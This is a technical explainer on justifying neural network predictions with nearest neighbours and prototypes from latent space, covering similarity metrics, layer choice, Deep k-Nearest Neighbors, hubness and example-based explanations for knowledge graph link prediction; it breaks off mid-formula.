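# Explaining a model's predictions with nearest neighbours and prototypes from its latent space

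## What is an explanation by similar examples?

An explanation by similar examples justifies a machine learning model's prediction by showing, next to it, a few stored cases that the model represents in much the same way as the new one. Researchers use the method mostly on neural networks, whose predictions depend on thousands or millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret directly. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make such predictions understandable to people. Alternatives include heat maps, which mark the pixels or words that mattered most. Other names for the method are case-based, example-based and similarity-based explanation.

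Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "cat". When a user asks why, the system shows three photographs of cats from the classifier's training data. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasoning behind this kind of explanation roughly as follows: this image is a cat because similar images in the past were also cats. The reasoning is easy to follow, but the meaning of "similar" is less obvious than it looks.

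The three photographs came from a search inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input is that input's embedding, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Each embedding is a point in this space, so software can measure the distance between any two. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the new photograph were at (0.9, 0.2), a stored photograph at (0.8, 0.3) would be about 0.14 away and another at (0.1, 0.9) would be about 1.06 away. The closer one is a neighbour. The stored cases that the software searches are called the corpus, which is often the training data but need not be.

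Real embeddings are much longer. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained an eight-layer network on 1.2 million images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's last hidden layer represents each image as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The paper shows five test images, each beside the training images whose vectors were closest to its own.

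A prototype is a single case, vector or graph that represents a group of cases. For example, the prototype for forty tabbies could be the most typical one or the average of their embeddings. A developer can choose a set of prototypes once and reuse it for new inputs, whereas the nearest neighbours depend on the input.

### Explaining afterwards and deciding by comparison

In the cat example, the network made its prediction before anyone looked for neighbours. Its last layer used the embedding to compute one score per class, and the class with the highest score became the prediction. No stored photographs were used. The three cats are therefore a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training for a model that was not designed to provide explanations.

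Other models do decide by comparison. The network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) classifies a handwritten digit by how close its embedding lies to a set of prototypes, so it labels an image a 3 because the image resembles a prototypical 3. An unclear 9 would lie close to prototypes of both 4 and 9. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) still uses this design. Its prototypes are patches of actual training instances, and the explanation ranks them by how much each one added to the score of the predicted class.

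An ordinary network can also be converted to predict from similar examples. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) keep a trained language model's embeddings but hand the final decision to a simpler method, such as a vote among the nearest training examples. The neighbours then determine the wrapper's prediction, but Su and colleagues point out that this can differ from the original network's prediction.

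On the screen, all these systems could show the same three cats.

### Where the idea comes from

Case-based reasoning is an older branch of AI in which programs solve new problems by looking up similar ones with known solutions. In its standard cycle, a program retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the result for later (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*). Explanation by similar examples mainly borrows the retrieval step. Its advocates argue that people already reason from precedent, for example in medicine and law, and so need little training to understand these explanations.

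Around 1999, two groups independently applied this to neural networks, according to the history in Keane and Kenny (2019), *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. In the United States, Rich Caruana and colleagues had a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, they computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's vector of hidden-unit activations and that of every training case, and proposed showing the closest patients. Their paper reported no detailed results or user trials. A South Korean group weighted the input features instead of using the hidden layer. One of its methods set a feature to zero, measured how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training set. Features that changed the prediction a lot counted for more in the search for similar cases.

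Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane later named such pairings "twin systems". In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), they paired a neural network with a nearest-neighbour program that works on the same data. For example, if a network predicts house prices accurately but gives no reasons, its twin extracts from the network how much each feature counted, uses those weights to find similar houses, and presents their known prices as grounds for the prediction. Twin systems differ from the more common hybrids, in which the network only prepares features and the case-based program makes the prediction. In a literature search, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 papers and found 34 that described true twins, covering 21 separate systems.

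### Four steps from prediction to example

Nearly all post hoc methods of this kind embed the cases, retrieve some of them, filter or merge the retrieved cases, and present the result. Each step involves choices that the user does not see.

The software embeds the corpus by running every stored case through the network once and saving the vectors, then does the same for the new input. The designer chooses which vectors to save. Those from the last hidden layer are a common choice, but Hanawa and colleagues also tested vectors from all hidden layers joined end to end, and *NObSP* (2026) describes a search over vectors of contributions to the predicted class.

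Retrieval needs a relevance metric, a function *R* that scores how strongly a stored case relates to the input. Hanawa and colleagues define the explanation as the training case *z* with the highest value of *R*(*z*_test, *z*), where *z*_test consists of the new input and the model's predicted label. They use the predicted label because the true one is normally unknown. Retrieval also needs a limit on how far to search. *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) lists three ways to set it: return every case within a fixed radius, widen the search until it finds a set number of cases, or widen it until it finds that number with a particular label. A search for the three nearest cases always returns three, but Poché and colleagues warn that in sparse regions these may be too far away to be relevant. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers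 neighbour and prototype methods among others, therefore recommends that published explanations include checks on the quality of the neighbours. The training data must also be available to search, and Dodge notes that it may be private, or too large and unstructured to access easily.

Filtering discards neighbours that fail some condition. The usual reason is that a picture of a dog makes no sense to a user as support for a "cat" prediction, so the designer keeps only neighbours with the predicted label. But if seven of the ten nearest photographs show dogs, the prediction deserves some doubt, and showing only the three cats hides the reason for doubt. Such disagreement is not rare. In an earlier study of software that predicted reoffending, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features shared the label.

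Merging combines several examples into one. Suppose the three cat photographs are tagged "whiskers, striped, indoors", "whiskers, striped" and "whiskers, indoors". Strict aggregation keeps only the tags that all three share, which leaves "whiskers". Permissive aggregation keeps every tag and weights each by its count (whiskers three, striped two, indoors two). Strict aggregation may leave too few tags to explain much, while permissive aggregation may include incidental tags.

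The last step is to show the examples, which requires a compromise between brevity and completeness. Su and colleagues consider a prediction made by a vote of many neighbours. Showing them all would overwhelm the reader, but the few that fit on a screen may have a different majority from the full set, so that the explanation contradicts the prediction. Examples also come without a reason for their selection. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round. A person may suppose that the colour made them similar when the model had responded to the shape. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found a related problem with images of shirts. Given a pair that shared a particular feature, such as stripes, a search by ordinary similarity scores often returned shirts that had the same general look but lacked that feature.

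If the filter instead keeps only cases with a different prediction, the nearest one is a counterfactual example. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a farmer whose software forecasts a grass yield of 23 tons for the coming week. A similar example supports the forecast by showing that a week two years ago, with the same weather and fertiliser use, yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual shows that using twice the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. Some methods take counterfactuals from stored data and others generate them, but both kinds show where the prediction would change. Similar examples share the original prediction, so they don't show the farmer how to change the yield.

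### Three claims that one picture can make

A neighbour on the screen invites at least three conclusions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the stored case looks similar to the input to a person. One can test this by asking people, without using the model. Software could even find such cases by comparing raw pixels, but as Hanawa and colleagues observe, that comparison uses only the inputs and no information about the model.

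A stronger claim is that the model represents the two cases alike. Distance in latent space is direct evidence of this, and in a standard classifier it also limits how much the scores can differ. Suppose the last layer computes the score for "cat" as a weighted sum *w*·*h* of the embedding *h*. The scores of two embeddings *h* and *h*′ can then differ by at most ‖*w*‖ × ‖*h* − *h*′‖, the length of the weight vector times the distance between the embeddings. Very close neighbours therefore get almost the same score, but two photographs can get identical scores and still lie far apart.

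The strongest claim is that the stored case caused the prediction. This is true when the model predicts by a vote among neighbours, in the sense that the case's label is counted. In an ordinary network, a training case affects the prediction only through the weights, which all the other training cases also helped to set. Its influence is how much the prediction would change if the case were removed and the network retrained, and a short distance between the case and the input in latent space does not establish that influence.

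In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images were labelled 0 but looked like 6s. The distances confirm that the network represented the images alike. These training images may well have caused the error, but confirming that would require removing them and training the network again.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Visible similarity between an example and the input contributes only to plausibility. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend because the explanation is persuasive, even though it has little to do with what the model computed. They argue that human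 evaluators cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They would hold models with built-in explanations to the same tests as post hoc methods. Because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Dodge argues that showing similar examples, such as three cats, beside a prediction is sound only when the model is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to it. For any other model, the display presupposes a structure that the model lacks, and he has said of designers who use it anyway, "you are lying to people". Kenny and Keane claim less for their twin systems than this objection assumes. They distinguish explanations that describe how a system reached its output from explanations that offer evidence for the output, and they place twin systems nearer to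 the latter. Whether a post hoc display is faithful to an ordinary network depends largely on its caption. "The network gives these photographs similar embeddings" is true, and anyone with access to the network can check it. It would be false to write that the network chose "cat" by comparing the user's photograph with the examples.

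## What makes two inputs near each other inside a model?

The stored cases that count as near an input depend on the similarity formula and the layer the embeddings come from. Changing either can change which cases are retrieved, even with the same network and corpus.

### Three measures that can disagree

Most searches use one of three measures. For two vectors *a* and *b*:

- Euclidean distance, ‖*a* − *b*‖, is the straight-line gap between the two points: the square root of the summed squared differences. Smaller means nearer.
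- The dot product, *a*·*b*, multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Larger means nearer.
- Cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose the query is at (2, 1) and the corpus holds three cases.

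| Stored case | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 1.5) | **0.71** | 0.949 | 4.5 |
| B (4, 2) | 2.24 | **1.000** | 10 |
| C (6, 0.5) | 4.03 | 0.928 | **12.5** |

Each measure gives a different nearest case. A is nearest by straight-line distance. B is nearest by angle because it points in the same direction as the query, though it is twice as long. C is the farthest away and has the largest angle from the query, but it has the highest dot product because it is so long.

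Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine similarity disagree only because vectors differ in length. The identity ‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2*a*·*b* links them. If the software first rescales every vector to length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), and all three measures rank the cases identically.

Rescaling discards the embedding's length, which the network may use. In a standard classifier, doubling the embedding doubles every class score (ignoring any constant term), so B would get twice the query's scores even though their cosine similarity is 1. The limit on how far two neighbours' scores can differ therefore applies to Euclidean distance but not to cosine similarity.

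Cosine has another weakness in the many language models that place most words in a narrow cone of the latent space, a property called anisotropy. As Nastase and Merlo (2025) note in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, almost any two vectors then have a high cosine, which makes the measure less informative. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple way to check whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

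### The choice of layer

In image models, early layers mostly group pictures that look alike, and later layers group pictures of the same kind of thing. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) used four models to search 100,000 images for the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog. At an early layer, the neighbours in all four models had green, natural backgrounds, often a lawn. At a middle layer, they were four-legged mammals, often in the same pose as the dog. At a late layer, the neighbours in three of the models were all dogs, often of the same breed, with more varied poses and backgrounds.

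To measure the effect of appearance, they then sorted images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, making nine groups in all. If the images lay at random in the latent space, about 15.2% of an image's ten nearest neighbours would share a group with it. At early layers the figure was over 48% for every model. It fell markedly in the late layers of the two models trained to classify images, but stayed high in DINOv2, which learned without labels, and in iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel. iGPT's late layers also lost the grouping by kind that its middle layers had. A layer's depth is therefore a poor guide to what neighbours share unless one also knows the model's training task.

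Training rewards a classifier only for naming the right class, so once the last hidden layer separates cats from dogs, nothing in the training requires it to keep tabbies apart from Siamese. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on neural decoding (identifying what a person saw from brain signals), reports a similar loss of detail. Image retrieval was most accurate with an intermediate layer, and accuracy fell sharply at the final one. For a picture of an ostrich, the final layer retrieved sheep, pigeons and dogs, while the intermediate layer also matched the tall, slender shape.

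Practitioners still usually search the last hidden layer. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) gives the common reasons: earlier layers have many more numbers, which slows the search, and they may capture meaning poorly or mix features together. The last hidden layer also suits explanation because closeness there limits how much two images' scores can differ, whereas later layers can separate images that were close at an early layer.

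### Searching every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the choice by searching all the layers and checking whether the neighbours' labels agree. Their method takes an ordinary trained network and stores the output of every layer for every training case. For a new input *x*, it finds the *k* training cases with the highest cosine similarity at each layer λ and collects their labels in a list Ω_λ. It then scores each candidate label *j* by counting the collected labels that differ from it:

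α(*x*, *j*) = Σ_λ |{*i* ∈ Ω_λ : *i* ≠ *j*}|

Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of the label. A high count means the training data give the label little support. The count is hard to interpret on its own, because neighbours at early layers have mixed labels even when the input is ordinary.

The method therefore compares the count with those of a calibration set, a group of labelled cases that the network did not train on. For each calibration case, the software computes the nonconformity of the true label. Call the collection of these values *A*. The score for label *j* is then the share of calibration cases that had at least as much disagreement:

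*p*_j(*x*) = |{α ∈ *A* : α ≥ α(*x*, *j*)}| / |*A*|

The label with the highest *p* becomes the prediction, and that *p* is its credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-highest *p*.

Suppose a network has four layers and *k* is 75, so the software collects 300 labels. If 270 are "cat", 20 are "dog" and 10 are something else, the nonconformity of "cat" is 30 and that of "dog" is 280. If 600 of 750 calibration cases had a nonconformity of 30 or more, the credibility of "cat" is 600/750, or 0.8. If only 15 had 280 or more, "dog" scores 0.02 and the confidence is 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. A credibility of 0.3 means that 30% of the calibration cases had equally weak or weaker support, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right.

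Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours and calibration sets of 750 or 850 cases on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. The method helped on inputs unlike the training data. When they gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, the probability it assigned to its chosen digit averaged 33%, while credibility averaged 6%. When they gave the house-number classifier photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. They also found mislabelled test images by searching for predictions that had high credibility but disagreed with the official label.

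Papernot and McDaniel's best-known example of explanation uses a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had suggested racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the original label, perhaps alongside skin colour. The idea came from looking at the neighbours, but the evidence for it came from cropping the picture. Although the method searches every layer, these neighbours came from the last hidden layer alone, so the example does not show what searching every layer adds to an explanation.

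### Comparing the metrics

Hanawa and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of relevance metrics for this purpose. They tested the three measures above and others that use gradients. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's output for a case is wrong. The gradient of the loss measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight in the network. If two cases have similar gradients, a small training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. The dot product of the two gradients estimates the size of this effect, while their cosine compares only their directions. Influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a training case, are a more elaborate form of the gradient dot product.

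They set three tests, each a minimum that a usable metric should meet:

- **Model randomization.** Rank all the training cases by relevance to an input, once with the trained network and once with the same network given random weights. The rankings should differ. The measure is Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders.
- **Identical class.** The most relevant training case should have the label that the model predicted.
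- **Identical subclass.** Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model to tell these two apart. The most relevant case should belong to the same original class as the input, so a cat should bring up a cat even if the model learned only a class that also contains frogs.

Hanawa and colleagues used two image datasets (MNIST's digits and CIFAR10's small photographs), two text datasets (questions and news items) and two datasets of numerical tables. The models ranged from logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to MobileNetV2, an image network with 2.2 million weights. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The table gives the average success rates.

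| Metric | Vectors compared | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean | last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean | all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine | raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine | last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine | all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
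| Dot product | raw inputs | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product | last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product | all hidden layers | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | gradients | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence (cosine form) | gradients | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel (another weighted dot product) | gradients | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
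| Gradient cosine | gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine. Among metrics that use only embeddings, cosine and Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer do about equally well, and the dot product does badly.

The last layer can lose more detail than the averages suggest. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR10, last-layer cosine found the right class every time but the right subclass only 32% of the time. Picking at random within the right merged class would succeed about 20% of the time, if the ten original classes are divided evenly among the merged ones. Cosine over all hidden layers found the right subclass 71% of the time, but it failed the randomization test. On MNIST, its rankings from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78, probably because early layers preserve much of an image's appearance even when their weights are random. Adding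 early layers to recover detail therefore makes the neighbours depend less on what the network learned.

The results also get worse when the user sees more than one example. For a small network on CIFAR10, the nearest case by last-layer cosine similarity had the predicted class 78% of the time, but the ten nearest cases all had it only 33% of the time. With gradient cosine similarity, the figures were 99% and 92%.

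#### Why long vectors spoil a metric

The dot product equals ‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖ cos(*a*, *b*), so a stored case with a very long vector can score higher than a better-matched one, as C did above. Hanawa and colleagues found this problem in influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product. These metrics repeatedly selected the very few training cases with extremely long gradients, whatever the class of the input. Long gradients typically belong to cases that the model gets badly wrong, such as mislabelled or unusual cases.

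Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length but does not always fix the problem. For influence functions, the change raised the class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on MNIST, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on CIFAR10 with a small network. Seldon's *Similarity*, a documentation page for a software library that computes these explanations, warns that the gradient dot product fails the class test, but its sample code uses the dot product.

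#### What a pass leaves open

Gradient cosine's near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks, because the metric receives the labels. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it factors into two parts:

cos(*g*, *g*′) = cos(*r*, *r*′) × cos(*x*, *x*′)

Here *g* is a gradient, *x* is an input, and *r* is the residual, which is the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the input's label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and a new photograph gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Using the predicted label "cat", its residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and its cosine with the photograph's residual is 0.98. A training dog with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and its cosine with the photograph's residual is −0.84.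 Only the label's own entry can be negative, so two inputs with the same label cannot have a negative residual cosine, while inputs with different labels often do.

Gradient cosine therefore tends to find the right class even when the model is poor. On CIFAR10, it scored 1.00 on the class test although logistic regression was right only 35% of the time. Its subclass score is better evidence for the metric, because the residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

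The subclass test can also count a faithful neighbour as a failure, such as a frog chosen for a cat when the network represents cats and frogs in the same way. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this by plotting the embeddings in two dimensions. The digits and the questions formed fairly clear clusters by subclass, but the CIFAR10 photographs and the news items formed only vague ones, so low scores on CIFAR10 may partly reflect the networks and not the metrics. On MNIST, cosine between raw pixels scored 0.95 on the subclass test without using the model, higher than the 0.89 of last-layer cosine. Neither of the label-based tests involved people.

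Only the randomization test, of the three, measures faithfulness, and it is easy to pass. It checks whether a metric depends on the trained weights, so a metric that turned those weights into arbitrary numbers would also pass. Last-layer cosine passed overall despite a correlation of 0.60 on one of the numerical data sets. These experiments date from 2020 and used small models, so the exact scores may not carry over to current models. The effect of vector length follows from the formula, so it applies to models of any size.

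### Hubs: the same few examples for everyone

Some stored cases are neighbours of a great many inputs, even when their vectors are not unusually long. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this hubness. They count a point's *k*-occurrence, the number of other points that have it among their *k* nearest neighbours. The average is always *k*, but in spaces with many dimensions a few points, called hubs, have very high counts. Many others, called antihubs, are not among the *k* nearest neighbours of any other point.

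The cause is easiest to see when every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In many dimensions, two such vectors are almost at right angles, so their dot product is small compared with their squared lengths, and the earlier identity becomes ‖*a* − *b*‖² ≈ ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖². The nearest *b* to a given *a* is then usually one with a small ‖*b*‖, so the same points, slightly nearer the centre than the rest, are nearest to almost every other point.

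An input's nearest neighbour inside a model need not be near it in any useful sense. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none was below 20. When all the distances are so similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest.

Real embeddings also have hubs, although they have more structure than random points. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (*GICDM*, 2026) measured hubness in four image models and one audio model, using lists of each point's five nearest neighbours. Without hubness, the most popular 1% of points would appear in these lists slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and under 1% of points would never appear. In the mildest case, ImageNet photographs embedded by DINOv2, the top 1% appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10%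 never appeared. For the same photographs embedded by VGG16, an older classifier, the figures were 12.6 times and 20%, so an image in the top 1% would be in about 63 lists on average, instead of five.

An explanation system could therefore use one photograph to justify dozens of unrelated predictions and never use a fifth of the corpus. A user who sees only one explanation cannot detect this. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns of the same effect in text retrieval, where hubs can appear in the results of many unrelated queries.

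Cosine helps only partly. Salvy and colleagues found that rescaling all vectors to length 1, which makes Euclidean distance rank cases as cosine does, cut the average popularity of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 times the overall average. Other methods correct the distance between two points for how crowded the space around them is. One of them divides the distance between points *i* and *j* by √(μ_i μ_j), where μ_i is the average distance from *i* to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a query is 6 units from a hub whose μ is 1, and 8 units from an ordinary case whose μ is 4. The query's own μ scales both distances equally, so we can leave it out. The hub's distance is then 6/√1 = 6 and the ordinary case's is 8/√4 = 4, which makes the ordinary case nearer. Repeating the correction until every μ is equal brought the top 1% down to 1.7 times the average and left almost no antihubs.

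Salvy and colleagues developed their method to evaluate image generators and did not test its value for explanations. A corrected search also changes what a caption can accurately state, because the example it returns is close to the query relative to its surroundings. The network may well give the rejected hub an embedding more similar to the query's than the example's is.

Metrics based on influence also tend to select the same few training examples for many inputs, because those examples have large gradients. In an illustration in *RelatIF* (2020), the most influential example for every possible test input was one of six outliers. Adjusting the metric for each example's overall effect on the model raised the number of such top-ranked examples to 66.

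But popular examples are sometimes the right ones to show. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam, and confirmed that the model had learned them. For messages covered by a rule, they then measured the share of returned examples that the same rule covered. With two examples per explanation, the share was 76% for influence functions and 20% for the version that suppresses outliers. Messages that followed or broke a rule often had a high loss, so suppressing outliers removed the examples that would have revealed the rule.

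### Does embedding distance track meaning?

Two texts that a model places near each other may not be similar in meaning, though people who see them side by side will tend to assume they are. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 text embedding models on physical quantities, where the correct distances are known. Although 2.5 metres is closer to 3 metres than to 7.5, the two models they examined most closely put it closer to 7.5 metres, apparently because both numbers are written with a decimal point.

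Across the 24 models, cosine similarity ordered pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 75%, and newer and larger models had no clear advantage. Opitz and Michail trained a regression to reweight the dimensions, to check whether the information was present but poorly weighted. Agreement with the true order, on a scale where 0 is unrelated and 100 is perfect, rose only from 33 to 36 on average. They found that similarity followed the spelling of the expressions more than the quantities.

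Embeddings can also contain the same information without being close. Nastase and Merlo represented each sentence in several ways, including the average of its word vectors and the vector of a marker that stands for the whole sentence. In two of the four models, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet they performed about equally well on 216 language tasks. In another model, they were close together but performed differently. These results show that cosine similarity can miss shared information that lies in weighted combinations of dimensions. They are only indirect evidence against neighbour searches, because a search compares vectors of one kind and Nastase and Merlo compared different kinds.

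Translating embeddings into readable features, such as "is an animal" or "is bright", may not reveal what two neighbours share. The usual method trains a second model to predict such features from word embeddings. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction is not Explanation* that this second model could predict even random features to some degree. They conclude that successful prediction reflects geometric similarity between the embeddings and the feature vectors, and does not prove that the embeddings encode the named features.

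Neighbours can still be useful for explanation. If a model treats 2.5 and 7.5 as alike, an explanation should reveal it. But the reader may credit the wrong feature, as with the two red, round objects described earlier. A pharmacist who sees a prescription for 2.5 mg next to a "similar" one for 7.5 mg may assume that the model compared the doses, when the two texts were close because they are spelled alike.

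## How are neighbours sampled and filtered into examples?

A neighbour found in latent space can't always serve as an example. In a knowledge graph, each neighbour is one person, place or language, while the prediction to be explained is a whole fact. The software has to assemble facts from the neighbours and discard any that the graph doesn't contain.

A knowledge graph is a database of facts written as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Large graphs always lack some true facts, and link prediction is the task of finding them. A knowledge graph embedding model learns a vector for every entity and every predicate, then scores how plausible a triple is. AmpliGraph's *Background*, a documentation page for a library of such models, gives the scoring function of an early one called TransE:

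*f*(*s*, *p*, *o*) = −‖*e*_s + *e*_p − *e*_o‖

A triple scores higher the closer the sum of its subject and predicate vectors is to its object vector. Suppose the singer Billy Idol is at (1, 2), the predicate "languages" is (3, 1) and English is at (4, 3). The sum is (4, 3), so (Billy Idol, languages, English) scores 0, the highest possible value. If French is at (4, 2.5), (Billy Idol, languages, French) scores −0.5.

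Similar entities tend to end up with similar vectors, as *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (2020) notes. In TransE, this closeness also limits how far scores can differ. If *s*′ replaces the subject and *o*′ replaces the object, then

|*f*(*s*′, *p*, *o*′) − *f*(*s*, *p*, *o*)| ≤ ‖*e*_s′ − *e*_s‖ + ‖*e*_o′ − *e*_o‖

A triple that joins a near neighbour of the subject to a near neighbour of the object gets nearly the same score as the target triple. If it is also a known fact, it makes a natural example.

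### Pairing neighbours into facts

Janik and Costabello built a method called ExamplE on this idea and described it in *Explaining Link Predictions in Knowledge Graph Embedding Models with Influential Examples* (2022). The patent record, the European Patent Office's *Methods and Systems for Generating Example-Based Explanations of Link Prediction Models* (2022), gives a priority date of 25 May 2021. For a target triple (*s*, *p*, *o*), the method works as follows:

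1. Find the *m* entities nearest to *s* and the *m* entities nearest to *o*.
2. Pair every neighbour of *s* with every neighbour of *o*. With the default *m* of 25, this makes 25 × 25 = 625 candidate pairs.
3. Keep a pair (*s*′, *o*′) only if the graph contains the triple (*s*′, *p*, *o*′).
4. Give each surviving triple a joint score for its closeness to the target, where lower means closer.

A later step merges the survivors into a single graph.

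One of Janik and Costabello's cases is the prediction (Billy Idol, languages, English). Some of the examples for it are people whose language in the graph is French or Russian, which looks odd as support for English. They are included because the filter checks the predicate but not the object, and French and Russian are among the neighbours of English. Such examples can rank high. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is the sum of the two distances. A singer 0.2 from Billy Idol whose language is 0.5 from English then scores 0.7, and ranks above a singer 0.9 from Billy Idol whose language is 0.1 from English, who scores 1.0.

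An example with a French-speaking singer is weak support for English over French, because it shows only that the model places Billy Idol near people with a recorded language and places French near English. The method could return several of the same examples to explain the triple (Billy Idol, languages, French), since it would start from the same 25 neighbours of Billy Idol and probably many of the same languages. A stricter filter could accept only examples with English as the object, but fewer would pass.

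Even without that requirement, ExamplE returns no example if none of the 625 candidates appears in the graph as a triple with the target's predicate. This is more likely for rare predicates and for entities with few recorded facts. A larger *m* helps, but the number of pairs grows with its square, so doubling *m* to 50 raises the number from 625 to 2,500. The extra neighbours are also farther away, and *m* doesn't limit their distance.

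The filter discards nearly all candidates even when nothing is wrong. If each of the 25 neighbours of Billy Idol has one recorded language, at most 25 of the 625 pairs can survive. The filter removes both false pairs and true facts missing from the graph, although the model is used to find missing facts. By the inequality above, TransE gives a discarded pair nearly the target's score whenever both neighbours are close. The user therefore sees only the few nearby triples that are known facts, not the unrecorded ones that the model may score just as highly.

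ExamplE takes about 5 seconds per triple on FB15k-237, a standard test graph with 14,505 entities and 310,079 triples. The sampling step compares the subject and the object with every entity, so a plain search makes about 29,000 distance calculations. The time this takes depends on the size of the graph and hardly at all on *m*. Filtering needs 625 lookups, which take almost no time with an index of the stored triples. Without one, scanning the whole list for each pair would take up to 194 million comparisons. Scoring is quick because only the candidates that pass the filter need it. None of these steps trains a model, whereas *KGEx*, a method Costabello later co-authored, samples random portions of the graph around the target triple and trains several new embedding models on each.

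### Searching for whole facts

A newer method avoids the pairing by searching for complete triples. In KGEPrisma, which Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Lucid*, describe, the vector of a triple is usually the vectors of its subject, predicate and object joined end to end. The software retrieves the 40 training triples nearest to the target by Euclidean distance. For vectors built this way, the squared distance is a sum of three parts:

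‖*v* − *v*′‖² = ‖*e*_s − *e*_s′‖² + ‖*e*_p − *e*_p′‖² + ‖*e*_o − *e*_o′‖²

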